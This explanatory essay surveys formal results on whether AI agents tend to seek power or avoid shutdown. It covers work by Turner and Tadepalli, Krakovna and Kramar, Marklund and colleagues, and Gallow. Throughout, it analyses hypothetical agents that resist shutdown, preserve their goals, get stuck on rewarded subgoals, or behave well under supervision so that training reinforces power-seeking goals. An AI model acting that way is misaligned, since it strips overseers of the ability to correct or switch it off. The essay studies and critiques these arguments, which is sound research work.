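The 2021 theorems describe agents that always find the best policy, which no trained system does. A year later, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, both then at Oregon State University, dropped that assumption in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. They assumed instead that a decision procedure is retargetable, meaning that changing one of its parameters, such as its utility function, can redirect its choice to other outcomes. If gaining power also opens up more outcomes, most settings of the parameter lead the procedure to gain power. As in 2021, "most" means most rearrangements, so Thorstad's case of the old lady counts against this result too.

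### One option against two

Suppose Pac-Man's game can end in three ways. A ghost eats him now, or he survives and finishes with a cherry or an apple. The three endings have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, so there are six arrangements. The table shows what four procedures do in each.

| Utility of ghost, cherry, apple | Maximiser picks | Minimiser picks | Boltzmann agent's chance of fruit | Satisficer's chance of fruit |
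|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | ghost | apple | 0.7% | 50% |
| 10, 0, 5 | ghost | cherry | 0.7% | 50% |
| 5, 10, 0 | cherry | apple | 99.3% | 50% |
| 5, 0, 10 | apple | cherry | 99.3% | 50% |
| 0, 10, 5 | cherry | ghost | over 99.9% | 100% |
| 0, 5, 10 | apple | ghost | over 99.9% | 100% |

The maximiser ends up with fruit in four of the six arrangements, because two of the three endings that can have the highest utility are fruit. The same is true of the lowest utility, so a minimiser, which always picks the worst ending available, avoids the ghost just as often.

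A Boltzmann-rational agent usually picks good outcomes but sometimes picks bad ones. It chooses each with probability proportional to e^(u/T), where u is the outcome's utility and T, the "temperature", sets how random the choice is. With T set to 1, as in the table, this agent also favours fruit in four arrangements.

A satisficer picks at random among the outcomes that are good enough, here those worth at least 3. It favours fruit in two arrangements, is evenly split in the other four, and never favours the ghost. Turner and Tadepalli state in a caption that two-thirds of the arrangements favour fruit under all four procedures, but their own figures for the satisficer don't support this. Their theorem still holds because it ignores ties.

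The four procedures give similar results because they depend only on the utilities, not on which outcome is which. Averaged over the six arrangements, such a procedure must choose each outcome with probability one-third, so it chooses one of the two fruits with probability two-thirds.

Turner and Tadepalli use "stubborn" for a procedure that always picks the ghost, whatever the utilities. Rearranging the utilities doesn't change its choice, so it isn't retargetable and the theorem doesn't apply to it.

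### The theorem

Let A and B be two sets of outcomes, such as the ghost and the two fruits. A setting of the parameter favours B if it makes the procedure more likely to choose from B than from A. A procedure is retargetable from A to B in n ways if, for every orbit, there are n rearrangements that meet three conditions:

1. Each of them turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B.
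2. The new settings are still among those under consideration.
3. Two different rearrangements never produce the same new setting, even when they start from different ones.

By the theorem, every orbit then contains at least n times as many settings favouring B as favouring A. To prove it, suppose k settings in an orbit favour A. Each of the n rearrangements turns these into k distinct settings that favour B. By the third condition, the n groups don't overlap, so at least nk settings favour B.

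For the maximising Pac-Man, n is 2. One rearrangement swaps the utilities of the ghost and the cherry, and the other swaps those of the ghost and the apple. Applying each swap to the two arrangements that favour the ghost produces all four that favour fruit.

The 2021 paper proved only that at least as many reward functions favor the larger set of options as favor the smaller. Turner and colleagues conjectured that if one set had 500 times as many options, at least 500 times as many reward functions would favor it. Turner and Tadepalli prove this for cases where the larger set contains 500 copies of the smaller one.

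The parameter needn't be a utility function. In another of their examples, a procedure takes a whole number from 1 to 6 and picks the ghost if the number is 1 and a fruit otherwise. Swapping 1 with any of the other five numbers changes the choice from the ghost to a fruit, so the procedure is retargetable in five ways, although it has nothing anyone would call a goal.

"Most" works here like a majority vote, and majority preferences can form a cycle. After the paper came out, a commenter gave Turner an example with three options and three settings. The first option has chances of 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6 under the three settings, the second has 3/6, 1/6 and 2/6, and the third has 2/6, 3/6 and 1/6. The first beats the second under two settings, the second beats the third under two, and the third beats the first under two. Pairwise comparisons therefore don't always identify an overall favourite.

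### Which procedures it covers

Turner and Tadepalli prove the result for any procedure whose choice depends only on the expected utilities of the available options. This includes odd cases, such as an agent that picks the plan whose expected utility is closest to 1. The larger set of options must still contain exact copies of the smaller one, and the swaps between them must leave the full list of options unchanged. The theorem therefore relaxes the 2021 paper's assumptions about the agent much more than its assumptions about the world.

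The satisficer matters most for safety because a machine told to make at least 100 paperclips, rather than as many as possible, may still be likely to seek power. Suppose a thousand plans would produce 100 paperclips and 990 of them begin with gaining control of something. A satisficer that picks among them at random will begin that way 99% of the time. This depends on the choice being random, since a machine that stopped at the first adequate plan it found might just buy some wire and bend it into paperclips.

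A similar condition limits the result for quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016 as a safer alternative to maximisers. A quantilizer picks at random from, say, the best 10% of options, according to some starting distribution over all of them. The proof requires this distribution to be uniform, so it doesn't apply if most of the weight is on ordinary, modest plans.

Turner has also pointed out that a system trained to imitate people isn't retargetable through a utility function. It tends to reproduce what is in its training examples, so it is closer to a procedure that makes the same choices whatever utility function it is given.

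For systems trained by reinforcement learning, the theorem applies to the training process, which takes a reward function as input and produces a policy. The theorem requires that swapping the rewards would have produced a policy that behaves differently, but it doesn't require that anyone be able to redirect the finished agent.

In the simplest case, an agent chooses repeatedly among five actions with fixed rewards. It usually takes the action that has given the highest reward so far, but occasionally tries one at random. At the end, it settles on the action with the highest estimated reward. Given enough trials, it has almost certainly tried all five and so behaves like a maximiser. Turner and Tadepalli prove that, for any given action, at least four times as many reward functions favour the other four.

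### Leaving the first room

Turner and Tadepalli's larger example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player collects treasure in a temple full of traps. The game is hard for learning algorithms because rewards are rare. The player can move up, down, left or right, or jump.

Suppose the player has five possible actions and will die unless it first climbs down a ladder. If rewards depend only on the first action, most reward functions favour one of the other four. If rewards depend on what happens later, most favour climbing down, because a living player can reach many more outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli consider the first kind of retargetability less worrying but also less useful, since people want machines that they can direct towards results.

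Turner and Tadepalli next attach a reward to whatever is on the screen after 1,000 steps and ask whether the player will have left the first room. Far more screens are possible outside it, because there are other rooms, more items to carry and more possible scores. If there are n times as many screens outside as inside, at least n times as many reward functions favour leaving as staying. They count two screens that differ only in the score as separate outcomes, so the argument has the same weakness that Thorstad exposed with his sheep in Dreamland.

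A more realistic version rewards only the items the player is carrying at the end, with one weight each for keys, swords, torches and amulets. The result depends on how well the algorithm explores. DQN, a well-known algorithm from 2015, never learns to leave the first room, so it stays there whatever the weights are. Suppose instead that an algorithm can explore three more rooms, one of which has a sword, and that the items have different positive weights. If the player stays in the first room with the key, the key must have a higher weight than the sword, and swapping those two weights makes the player leave to get the sword.

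This argument depends on the positive weights. If every item had a negative weight, the player would do best to stay where it was and pick up nothing, and no swap would change that.

Turner and Tadepalli suggest that better algorithms will generally be more retargetable, because people value algorithms that can learn many different tasks. They expected Go-Explore, a 2021 algorithm that explores much better than DQN, to be more retargetable than DQN, though they didn't prove it. By the same reasoning, the reinforcement-learning agents of 2022 couldn't learn the complicated series of actions needed to resist shutdown, whatever the reward, so they didn't resist it. The tendency should therefore appear as training improves.

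This comes closer to a testable prediction than anything in the 2021 paper. Researchers could swap the rewards in a simulated world and see whether the trained behaviour follows. But the step from there to machines that seek power over people is speculation, as the paper says.

### What this adds to the stories

Novelists and film-makers explain a machine's behaviour by what it wants or what people told it to do. In the Pac-Man example, the maximiser, the minimiser and the procedure that reads a number from 1 to 6 share no purpose, and the last has none. All three tend to avoid the ghost because only one of the three outcomes involves dying. Nothing in the stories from Čapek to Hogan suggests that a machine trying to do as badly as possible would be as likely to avoid being switched off as one trying to do well.

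Choosing an outcome doesn't require much intelligence either, but reaching it can. Turner and Tadepalli compare turning a steering wheel at random with driving to a destination picked at random. Similarly, a Pac-Man that moves at random soon runs into a ghost, while one that picks an ending at random and knows how to reach it will usually have to survive for a while first. Counting outcomes explains which ones a machine will tend to choose, but someone still has to build a machine that can reach them.

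The theorem covers so many procedures partly because it uses "seek" in a weak sense. A procedure that picks from the larger set because of a number it received hasn't sought anything in the ordinary sense. A larger set of outcomes also doesn't always mean more power. One critic observed online that a room with a few extra atoms in it has vastly more possible states, yet nobody would expect a trained agent to prefer that room. The critic also pointed out that an engineer who wants an agent to stop at step 436 can reward it for stopping there, however many other steps it could have stopped at.

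Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that they haven't proved anyone will build a machine that seeks power over the world. They add that some of the behaviour they describe would be welcome, since the owner of a map-making robot would want it to avoid being deactivated.

### What reward does to an agent

In both papers, Turner largely treated the reward function as a description of what the trained agent wants. He had changed his mind by the time the 2022 paper appeared. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), an essay that grew out of conversations with the researcher Quintin Pope, he argues that treating reward this way is usually a mistake.

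Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. Turner argues that each press strengthens the computations that led the robot to put the trash away, so the robot may come to care about trash, whereas on the usual account it learns to want the button pressed. The robot hasn't been thinking about the button, so the presses haven't reinforced any such thoughts, and it has no particular reason to seize the button.

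Training selects for agents that receive a lot of reward, but those agents may not care mainly about reward. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, and most people care mainly about other things. Training also selects for everything that goes along with reward. If the goal in training is always the only red object, training selects for reaching red objects as strongly as it selects for getting reward.

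Some algorithms provably converge on the policy that earns the most reward, but Turner replies that those proofs assume conditions that don't hold in the real world. For example, a robot that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

In November 2022 Turner corrected the essay's account of how reward strengthens an agent's computations, and in September 2023 he narrowed its scope to "model-free policy gradient" methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly without having it learn a model of the world. He also accepts that some people value reward for its own sake, so he doesn't rule out machines that would.

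If Turner is right, the 2021 result counts reward functions, which trained agents mostly don't pursue. This affects the 2022 theorem less, because it only requires that changing the parameter changes the behaviour. Swapping the reward for trash with the reward for bottles might well produce a robot that collects bottles, whether or not the robot cares about reward. In a footnote, Turner and Tadepalli admit that they use "reward function" somewhat loosely, and they cite the essay.

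The essay still relies on instrumental convergence. A robot that cares about collecting trash will leave its own button alone if it understands that pressing it would make it care about buttons instead, because it wants the trash to keep getting collected. Turner thinks the same reasoning applies to most goals an agent might learn. Pope adds that the robot would probably still want control of the button to stop anyone from changing its values, which would be power-seeking by a machine with no interest in reward.

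### Ngo's objection and Turner's later views

The AI researcher Richard Ngo had raised a related problem in an earlier online exchange about Turner's first theorems. He thought it was misguided to consider optimal policies at all, because the optimal policy for a human would probably include being born with an enormous amount of knowledge, and we can learn nothing from that about how people behave. He also argued that agents pursue the goals they have learned, which may be very different from their reward functions. Neural networks might be good at learning to follow rules but bad at learning to plan for consequences. Agents trained on almost any reward function could then do well without developing instrumental goals.

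Turner replied that optimal agents were a simplified model, like a physicist's spherical cow, and that complications could be added later. Ngo answered that some simplified models leave people with a worse understanding. Turner agreed that the difference between learned goals and reward functions was important, but remained "highly skeptical" that his theory made anyone reason worse.

Turner later added an undated note to one of his replies in that exchange. In it, he wrote that Ngo was "very right" about optimal policies and that not listening to him was "a serious error" that made Turner's work much less influential. But Turner still defends the theorems as interesting results about an agent's internal utility function, meaning the goals it uses when it plans.

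He took a similar position on 18 February 2023, when he announced the 2022 paper online. He wrote that the 2021 paper makes the mistake about reward "super strongly" and the later one makes it less strongly. He had delayed posting the new result for fear of reinforcing what he saw as subtly misguided worries about utility maximisation. He still considered the theorems informative about agents that "care about things", such as how many diamonds or paperclips a decision leads to. He also thought the 2022 paper, unlike its predecessor, had a chance of applying to realistic agents and training.

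By 5 March 2024 Turner was much harsher. In an essay criticising common arguments for AI risk, he wrote that he had misdirected thousands of hours into proving power-seeking theorems, and called himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments". He repeated other critics' example of a neural network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 sample problems. Almost all the functions that fit those 992 answers give wrong answers elsewhere, so counting functions would wrongly predict that the network fails on new problems. Training doesn't pick at random among the functions that fit, and Turner concluded that one can't predict what it will produce by counting them.

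In that essay he mainly disputed the claim that language models will come to deceive and plot against their developers even if nobody trains them to pursue goals. He excluded systems that people deliberately train to be autonomous agents, and said he still worried about people turning AI systems into agents and giving them large projects. In September 2024 he added that he no longer felt especially gloomy about the technical problem of aligning AI, and that most of the remaining danger he saw came from misuse.

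## Results about training: which goals an agent ends up with

Turner and Tadepalli treat training as a procedure that turns rewards into behaviour, and their theorem doesn't cover which goal the trained agent has. Two other papers include the agent's goal in the mathematics. In one, developers reward the right behaviour, but the agent can have a different goal that affects its behaviour only in a new situation. In the other, the rewards are slightly wrong, because people approve of useful steps as well as the results they want.

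### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, accept two common criticisms of the earlier theorems: that a trained agent may not pursue its training reward, and that developers shape its goals instead of drawing them at random from all possible goals. They ask whether agents still tend to avoid shutdown when we count only the goals that training allows.

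They divide the states of the world into those the agent visited during training and those it didn't. For each visited state, they note which action the trained agent takes. A reward function belongs to the "training-compatible goal set" if it makes all of those actions optimal. The agent could have any goal in this set and behave the same way in training.

One example is CoinRun, a video game that rewards the agent for reaching a coin. In training, the coin is always at the end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" are both compatible with the rewards the agent receives. When experimenters put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, which means that the agent competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation even though it received correct feedback throughout training.

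### A robot in a strange building

Suppose someone trains the coffee robot in the office, then carries it to a building it has never seen. It starts in the lobby, where it can switch itself off or enter one of three rooms. It can stay in any room indefinitely, but it can't return to the office. Its discount rate is 0.9.

The agent's goal assigns the rewards 100, 3, 2 and 1 to Off and the three rooms in some order. Training in the office gave it no feedback about any of these places, so all 24 orders fit its training equally well. The agent receives the reward for Off only once, because the run ends there. In a room, it receives the reward at every step, and with the discount, these rewards add up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 times the room's reward.

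If Off has the 100, switching off is worth 100 and the best room is worth 30, so the robot switches itself off. This happens in 6 of the 24 orders. In the other 18, a room has the 100 and is worth 1,000, so the robot stays on.

Krakovna and Kramar's theorem generalises this count. It assumes that:

1. there are finitely many states and actions;
2. the agent has learned a goal, which a reward function can represent, and acts optimally for it;
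3. no reward is negative;
4. the agent can't get back to any training state from the new situation;
5. there are n states that the agent can reach and keep returning to, each often enough that its discounted visits add up to more than 1.

In each orbit, the compatible goals that favour avoiding shutdown then outnumber those that favour shutting down by at least n to 1. If each compatible goal is equally likely, the agent avoids shutdown with probability at least about n/(n + 1). For the robot in the lobby, n is 3, which gives the 18 out of 24.

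The proof applies Turner and Tadepalli's theorem. If shutting down is optimal, receiving Off's reward once must be worth more than receiving the reward of any of the n states repeatedly, so Off must have a higher reward than each of them. Swapping Off's reward with that of any one of these states makes shutting down suboptimal. The n swaps produce different goals because each gives Off's original reward to a different state.

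More patience can raise n. Suppose the building also has a basement 25 steps away. At a discount rate of 0.9, the discounted visits to the basement add up to only 0.8, so the basement doesn't count toward n. At 0.95 they add up to 5.8, so n rises to 4 and the guaranteed share rises from three-quarters to four-fifths.

### What the robot passed up in training

The proof also depends on rearranging rewards in unseen places without changing what the agent did in training. Krakovna and Kramar justify this by pointing out that those rewards don't affect the rewards the agent received. But a compatible goal must also make the agent's training behaviour optimal, and whether it does can depend on the rewards in places the agent chose not to visit.

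Suppose the office had a one-way door to the lobby all along, and the trained robot never used it. Suppose also that, under the robot's goal, the coffee round earns 20 per step, or 200 in total. If the reward of 100 is on Off, going through the door to switch off is worth 90 after one step's delay, so the robot should keep fetching coffee, as it did. If the 100 is on one of the rooms, going through the door is worth 900, so the robot would have left. Only the 6 orders that put the 100 on Off fit what the robot did in training, and a robot with any of those goals switches itself off once someone carries it to the lobby.

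The example meets all five conditions above, so the theorem needs a sixth, such as that the agent could not have reached the new situation during training. This seems reasonable for a robot that somebody carries to another building, or for separate levels of a video game. It is less reasonable for a system that had chances to take extra resources during training and didn't take them. Not taking them is evidence about the system's goals, but only if it knew what it was passing up.

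### One payment or many

In the 2021 model, a robot in Off collects Off's reward forever, but here it collects the reward only once. Suppose the four rewards are 10, 3, 2 and 1. Even if Off has the reward of 10, the best room is worth 30, so the robot never switches itself off. If the robot collected Off's reward at every step, shutting down would be best in 6 of the 24 ways to assign the rewards.

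The assumption that rewards are never negative matters for the same reason. If the rewards were −1, −2, −3 and −4, the robot would switch itself off in all 24 orders, because even a single reward of −4 is better than repeated rewards of −1 that add up to −10. In effect, Krakovna and Kramar assume that being on is never worse for the agent than getting no reward. This and the single reward from Off are the kind of assumptions about goals that Tarsney thinks weaken such theorems.

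The paper's title refers to power-seeking, but its theorem is only about shutdown, so the objection about premise shifting that Thorstad raises in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* also applies here.

### How likely is each compatible goal?

Krakovna and Kramar assume that training picks a goal uniformly at random from the compatible set, a simplifying assumption they would like others to relax. It improves on counting every goal, and it partly answers Thorstad's objection about permuted values, since it preserves everything the agent learned in training. But under a uniform draw, the rewards in the new building are unrelated to anything the robot learned in the office, whereas people who learn not to rob others on one street don't usually need a separate lesson for the next street.

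The CoinRun results are evidence against the assumption that an agent's goal is drawn uniformly from all the goals compatible with its training. Those goals include far more than reaching the coin or the end of the level, because a goal can assign almost any rewards in levels the agent has never seen. An agent with a goal drawn uniformly from this set would have no particular reason to run to the end of a new level. The CoinRun agents did run there, apparently because training had taught them something simple that carried over to new levels.

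Turner made a similar objection when Krakovna posted the result online. He described a network trained to steer a mouse through mazes in which the cheese was always near the top-right corner. In new mazes, it tended to head for that corner, and sometimes for the cheese. Very few of the goals that fit its training would have led anyone to expect this. Krakovna agreed that we can't in general predict what an agent will do somewhere new from the set of goals that fit its training, but argued that we can still predict from it that the agent will probably avoid shutdown. She also said the result wasn't meant to apply to language models.

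Her reply is fair, since we can predict that a robot will choose one of the rooms without knowing which. But the prediction still depends on how we count. Suppose the robot has learned either "fetch coffee" or "do what people ask", and someone in the lobby asks it to switch itself off. If we give the two goals equal weight, the chance that it stays on is one-half. If we instead count rewards over four outcomes, Off and three rooms, the chance is at least three-quarters. If we divide the rooms into 97 smaller ones, it is at least 97/98.

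An online essay, *counting arguments in ai safety*, compares the problem to drawing a random chord across a circle. Different ways of picking the chord at random give different answers to questions about its length, and we can't tell which answer is correct until we know what process produces the chord. For an AI system, that process is training, so we need to know which of the compatible goals training tends to produce.

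*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) applies Thorstad's point about robbing banks to shutdown: what helps with one goal may not suit all of an agent's goals together. In Krakovna and Kramar's model, the reward function already covers everything the agent cares about, so if a robot also values obedience, its reward function assigns a high reward to the Off state. The theorem includes this robot, but counts it among the minority of cases where the agent doesn't avoid shutdown.

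*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), which Richard Ngo co-wrote, argues informally that training would reinforce goals that motivate power-seeking. Krakovna and Kramar take their idea of a goal, as an internal representation of favoured and disfavoured outcomes, from Ngo's work. A system with power-seeking goals would behave well while it expected its supervisors to penalise anything else, so it would earn high reward, and the reward would strengthen those goals. This argument requires a system that understands it is in training. Krakovna and Kramar's robot doesn't need that understanding, because it only has to end up somewhere that its training didn't cover.

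### When people reward a useful step

The feedback can also be wrong. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give the example of Alice, whose AI assistant sees her choose vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables better, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. If she eats them for her health but the assistant assumes she likes them, it will serve her more vegetables when it should be looking for healthier ice cream. Marklund and colleagues show that even a small mistake of this kind can sometimes ruin an agent's behaviour.

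Their example is a Markov decision process with three states, called the common state, the instrumental goal and the terminal goal. We can picture it as a robot that collects parcels. The robot waits outside an office, and each minute it has a small chance, ε, of reaching the counter. Waiting outside is worth 0, while standing at the counter is worth −1 because the robot blocks the way. From the counter, it can either stay there or collect a parcel worth M, after which it has to go back outside and wait again.

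Let M be 100 and ε be 1/100. A robot that collects every parcel spends, on average, 100 minutes outside, one at the counter and one with the parcel. It earns 99 every 102 minutes, or about 0.97 per minute. In general, it earns ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε) per minute, and no policy does better.

Suppose the robot learns a proxy, a slightly different reward function that gives the counter a reward of M/20 instead of −1. When M is 100, this reward is 5.

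| State | True reward | Value, compared with waiting outside | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Counter | −1 | 97 | 5 |
| Parcel | 100 | 99 | 100 |

Under the proxy, a robot earns just over 1 per minute by collecting parcels (105 every 102 minutes) and 5 per minute by staying at the counter. The best policy for the proxy is therefore to reach the counter and stay there forever. By the true measure, this policy earns −1 per minute, the worst possible result.

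The M/20 proxy causes this failure only if the robot's average wait is more than 19 minutes. If the wait were 15 minutes, collecting parcels would earn about 6.2 per minute under the proxy, and the robot would collect them as intended.

### How slight a mistake is enough

The table's "value" column shows how much better off the robot is in each state once we include what comes next. The counter is nearly as valuable as the parcel, because the parcel comes next. Marklund and colleagues say that a proxy conflates reward and value if, apart from changes of scale and a constant, it is a mixture of the two:

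proxy = (1 − β) × reward + β × value

Here β, the degree of conflation, is above 0 and at most 1. In the parcel example, staying at the counter becomes the best policy once β passes about 2%. The proxy of 5 corresponds to a β of roughly 6%.

By Theorem 1, if β is always at least some fixed positive amount, then every policy that is best for the proxy earns −1 when M is large enough and ε is small enough. The proof, in the extended version of the paper (2025), works whenever ε is below a third of that amount and M is above 9 divided by the square of that amount. For 5%, this means ε below 1/60 and M above 3,600. The parcel example fails at much less extreme values, so these conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

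The theorem shows that any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, leads to the worst possible behaviour in some sufficiently harsh version of the example. In a given environment, slight conflation can still be harmless, as with the parcel robot, which behaves perfectly at 1%.

### Learning from people's choices

Theorem 2 describes one way that conflation could arise. In a standard method of reward learning, people compare two short pieces of behaviour, and an algorithm searches for the reward function that best explains their choices. The algorithm assumes that people judge only by the reward within each piece. Marklund and colleagues suppose that people also consider where the piece leaves the robot. Someone who sees one robot reach the counter and another stay outside will tend to prefer the first, because a parcel comes next.

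The theorem concerns comparisons between single steps from the same state. If the comparisons link all the states and the data is unlimited, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. This is complete conflation (β = 1). The algorithm fits people's choices perfectly but misinterprets them, so more data doesn't help.

Theorem 3 applies this to the three-state example. The robot ends up earning −1 for every ε between 0 and 1, provided M is greater than (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²). When ε is 1/100, a parcel worth slightly more than 1 is enough. Even when the robot gets in half the time, the parcel only has to be worth more than about 2.3, so with complete conflation it doesn't have to be especially rare or valuable.

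Marklund and colleagues' Theorem 1 applies only to their example, and they leave a more general theorem to future work. They think their definition of conflation is probably too strict to hold exactly in real settings, where they expect anticipated reward to influence what an algorithm learns in messier ways. With longer comparisons, the algorithm learns a combination of reward and value instead of pure value, but they expect that to cause severe misalignment too. They say future systems might separate ends from means, but doubt they would do so perfectly.

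They also give two conditions under which they expect similar trouble elsewhere. High-reward states must be hard to revisit, and other states must be easy to revisit and lead to reward but offer little themselves. *Montezuma's Revenge* meets both conditions. In a 2018 experiment by other researchers, an agent played the game with a reward function learned from people. It had to use a ladder to get a key, and completing the level ended the game. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Turner and Tadepalli used the same game to argue that most reward functions would send a capable player out of the first room. The 2018 agent didn't get that far, because the learned reward made the ladder worth staying on.

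### From ladders to off-switches

Marklund and colleagues briefly apply their argument to shutdown. Suppose people want an agent to switch itself off. Steps towards switching off are useful, so a conflated reward function rewards them. The agent can collect more reward by repeating these steps and never finishing, so it stays on.

In their example, the agent treats the steps towards shutdown as ends and stays on to keep taking them. Staying on is still a means, as it is for Russell's coffee robot, so the example doesn't quite fit their description of an agent that treats self-preservation as an end in itself. Self-preservation would become an end if, say, people kept preferring clips of a running robot because running robots bring coffee, and the algorithm learned to reward being on.

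Marklund and colleagues write about means in general, so extending their result to power is an inference. Suppose people judge a robot's progress partly by what it has to work with, such as tools, money or access to a building. An algorithm that learns from their judgements could reward the robot for having these things. If keeping them is easy and finishing the job is rare, the robot might keep collecting them and never do the job.

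The inference is weakest for the kind of power that worries people most, which is control over people. The counter gets a high score because people are glad to see the robot there. They would presumably not be glad to see it take control of them, so their choices should teach it that this is bad. The mechanism gives more reason to expect a robot that hoards things people approved of, though that could also become dangerous if people approved of giving it a lot.

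### Two ways for training to go wrong

*An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) finds that most explanations of how AI systems come to have instrumental goals involve either badly specified objectives or gaps in how training generalises. Marklund and colleagues' parcel robot is an example of the first, and Krakovna and Kramar's robot in the lobby is an example of the second.

The difference affects how easily developers would notice the problem. The parcel robot also stands at the counter during training, so its developers could see the problem on the first day and change the reward. Marklund and colleagues accept that the same is true of their own example, an AI therapist that keeps assigning a patient easy exercises and never cures him. They add that once the provider fixed this, the therapist might get stuck on some other useful step. Krakovna and Kramar's robot is harder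 to catch because it behaves perfectly until it reaches a place its developers never tested.

Yet the arithmetic is similar. In the lobby, a room worth 3 at every step is better than Off, which is worth 10 once. At the counter, 5 every minute is better than 100 every couple of hours. Both results depend on a modest reward that the agent can collect often and a large one that it can collect only once or rarely. Krakovna and Kramar build this in by making Off give its reward only once, whereas Marklund and colleagues state it as a condition to look for in real environments.

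### Misers, coal and subgoals

Stories about misers, who start saving money to live well but come to value saving more than living well, are much older than stories about robots. Čapek comes close to the same idea in *R.U.R.*, where the robots keep producing coal for nobody. People mostly want safety so that they can get on with their lives, but Williamson's humanoids treat it as the whole purpose of life. Neither writer, though, has a machine learn its goal from people's choices. Their makers directly assign the robots their work and the humanoids their Prime Directive.

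The idea also appears in the informal literature on AI, where Yudkowsky called it "subgoal stomp" and gave it a section in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. LessWrong's wiki entry *Subgoal Stomp* defines it as a case "in which an instrumental value becomes a terminal value". According to the entry, a bug can change the goals of a system that began with the right ones, or the designer can specify a subgoal as the main goal. The second case is closer to what happens to the parcel robot.

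An early version of Krakovna and Kramar's argument also appeared around this time. A mailing-list post by Dan Fabulich (2000) quotes Yudkowsky's remark that the best way to play chess doesn't obviously depend on whether a machine's ultimate goal is friendly or hostile. We therefore can't infer the machine's goal from its practice at chess. Yudkowsky worried that such a machine would learn a lot about its subgoals but very little about the goal they were meant to serve.

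Machine-learning researchers knew about the problem from experience. As Marklund and colleagues recount, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto warned in their 1998 textbook that an agent rewarded for subgoals might achieve them without achieving the real goal. In the same year, other researchers described a simulated cyclist that earned reward for moving closer to its destination and learned to circle it indefinitely. In 2015, another group found that people often reward an action for being a good choice, and showed that an agent that treats this feedback as immediate reward can get stuck in worthless states.

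The second mechanism was therefore already familiar when Marklund and colleagues wrote about it, but they added a way to work out when it matters. Sutton and Barto had warned designers not to reward subgoals, but their warning doesn't explain why a 1% mixture is harmless to the parcel robot while a 3% mixture keeps it at the counter forever.

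## Gallow and Tarsney: what random goals predict in decision theory

Krakovna and Kramar considered only goals that fit an agent's training. Two philosophers ask instead what we could predict about an agent if we knew nothing about its goals except that it pursues them rationally. J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), finds three biases in such an agent's choices, none towards resources or power as such, and calls the instrumental convergence thesis "mostly false". Tarsney replies that, on several natural definitions of power, the agent does tend to choose power. But he also proves that no definition of power can compare every pair of options and still predict which one the agent will choose.

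Gallow and Tarsney both use decision theory, the general theory of rational choice, instead of Markov decision processes. They treat goals as random to represent our ignorance of what those goals will be. Gallow grants Bostrom this assumption for the sake of argument, though he thinks it fair to expect that a system trained for a task will want to do that task.

### Drawing desires at random

Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia. He represents its desires by a function that gives each possible world a number, which is higher the better that world satisfies Sia. A "world" here is a way everything might turn out. To choose an act, Sia multiplies each world's number by the probability that the act leads to it, adds up the results and picks the act with the highest total. Since we don't know the numbers, we draw them at random under three conditions:

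1. We expect every world to satisfy Sia equally well on average.
2. A world is as likely to exceed that average by a given amount as to fall short of it by the same amount.
3. Learning how much Sia likes some worlds tells us nothing about how much it likes others.

He also assumes that a world includes Sia's own choices, so no two acts lead to the same world. If Sia wants to calculate digits of π, for example, calculating them without a break and calculating them after taking humanity apart for its atoms are different worlds, since Sia might dislike the interruption.

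Gallow proves that Sia is then equally likely to prefer either of two acts. The difference between the acts' totals is a weighted sum of independent numbers, each symmetric about the same average, so it is as likely to be positive as negative. This holds for any two acts, so in a single choice between conquering the world and taking up gardening, Sia would be equally likely to choose either.

### How weak a bias can be

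A bias can appear once there are three acts. Suppose one act is certain to lead to a particular world, and each of the other two is a coin toss between two worlds. Gallow also assumes that the values Sia assigns to the worlds all come from the same normal distribution (a bell curve). The average of two draws tends to be closer to the middle than a single draw, so the certain act is more often the best of the three, and also more often the worst. Sia chooses it about 36.6% of the time and each coin toss about 31.7% of the time. Without bias, each figure would be 33.3%. Gallow's own example is similar, with figures of about 38%, 33% and 29%.

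In a one-off choice, the bias can't grow much beyond this. Each rival is better than the certain act half the time, so Sia can't choose the certain act more than half the time, however unpredictable the rivals are. Gallow also proves that Sia chooses each of n acts with probability at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, which is 25% for three acts and 12.5% for four.

So Sia is biased towards acts that leave less to chance, but those acts don't necessarily bring power. Gallow points out that the results of better technology or a better mind are hard to foresee, so this bias might count slightly against pursuing either. If Sia is a new and disruptive kind of agent, even keeping it running may leave more to chance than switching it off.

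He also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, because they favour round numbers, but hardly anyone will say either. In the same way, Sia could be more likely to exterminate humanity than to devote itself to dancing the Macarena without being likely to do either.

### Keeping desires and keeping choices

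Gallow's other two biases appear when Sia makes one choice after another. Suppose it can end up with prize a or prize b, and it can first change its desires so that it will choose a. If it changes them, it ends up in a world with new desires and prize a. If it keeps them, it can choose the world it prefers from two others, one with each prize. When the values Sia assigns to these three worlds come from the same distribution, each world is equally likely to be the best, so Sia keeps its desires two times in three.

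Gallow considers desire preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, but it has exceptions. If Sia wants only to press a left-hand button as often as possible, it should do so even if each press makes it want to press the right-hand button instead. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a 2025 paper that Helena Ward and Jen Semler co-wrote, goes further and argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. That is compatible with Gallow's result, which is only that random desires more often favour preserving them.

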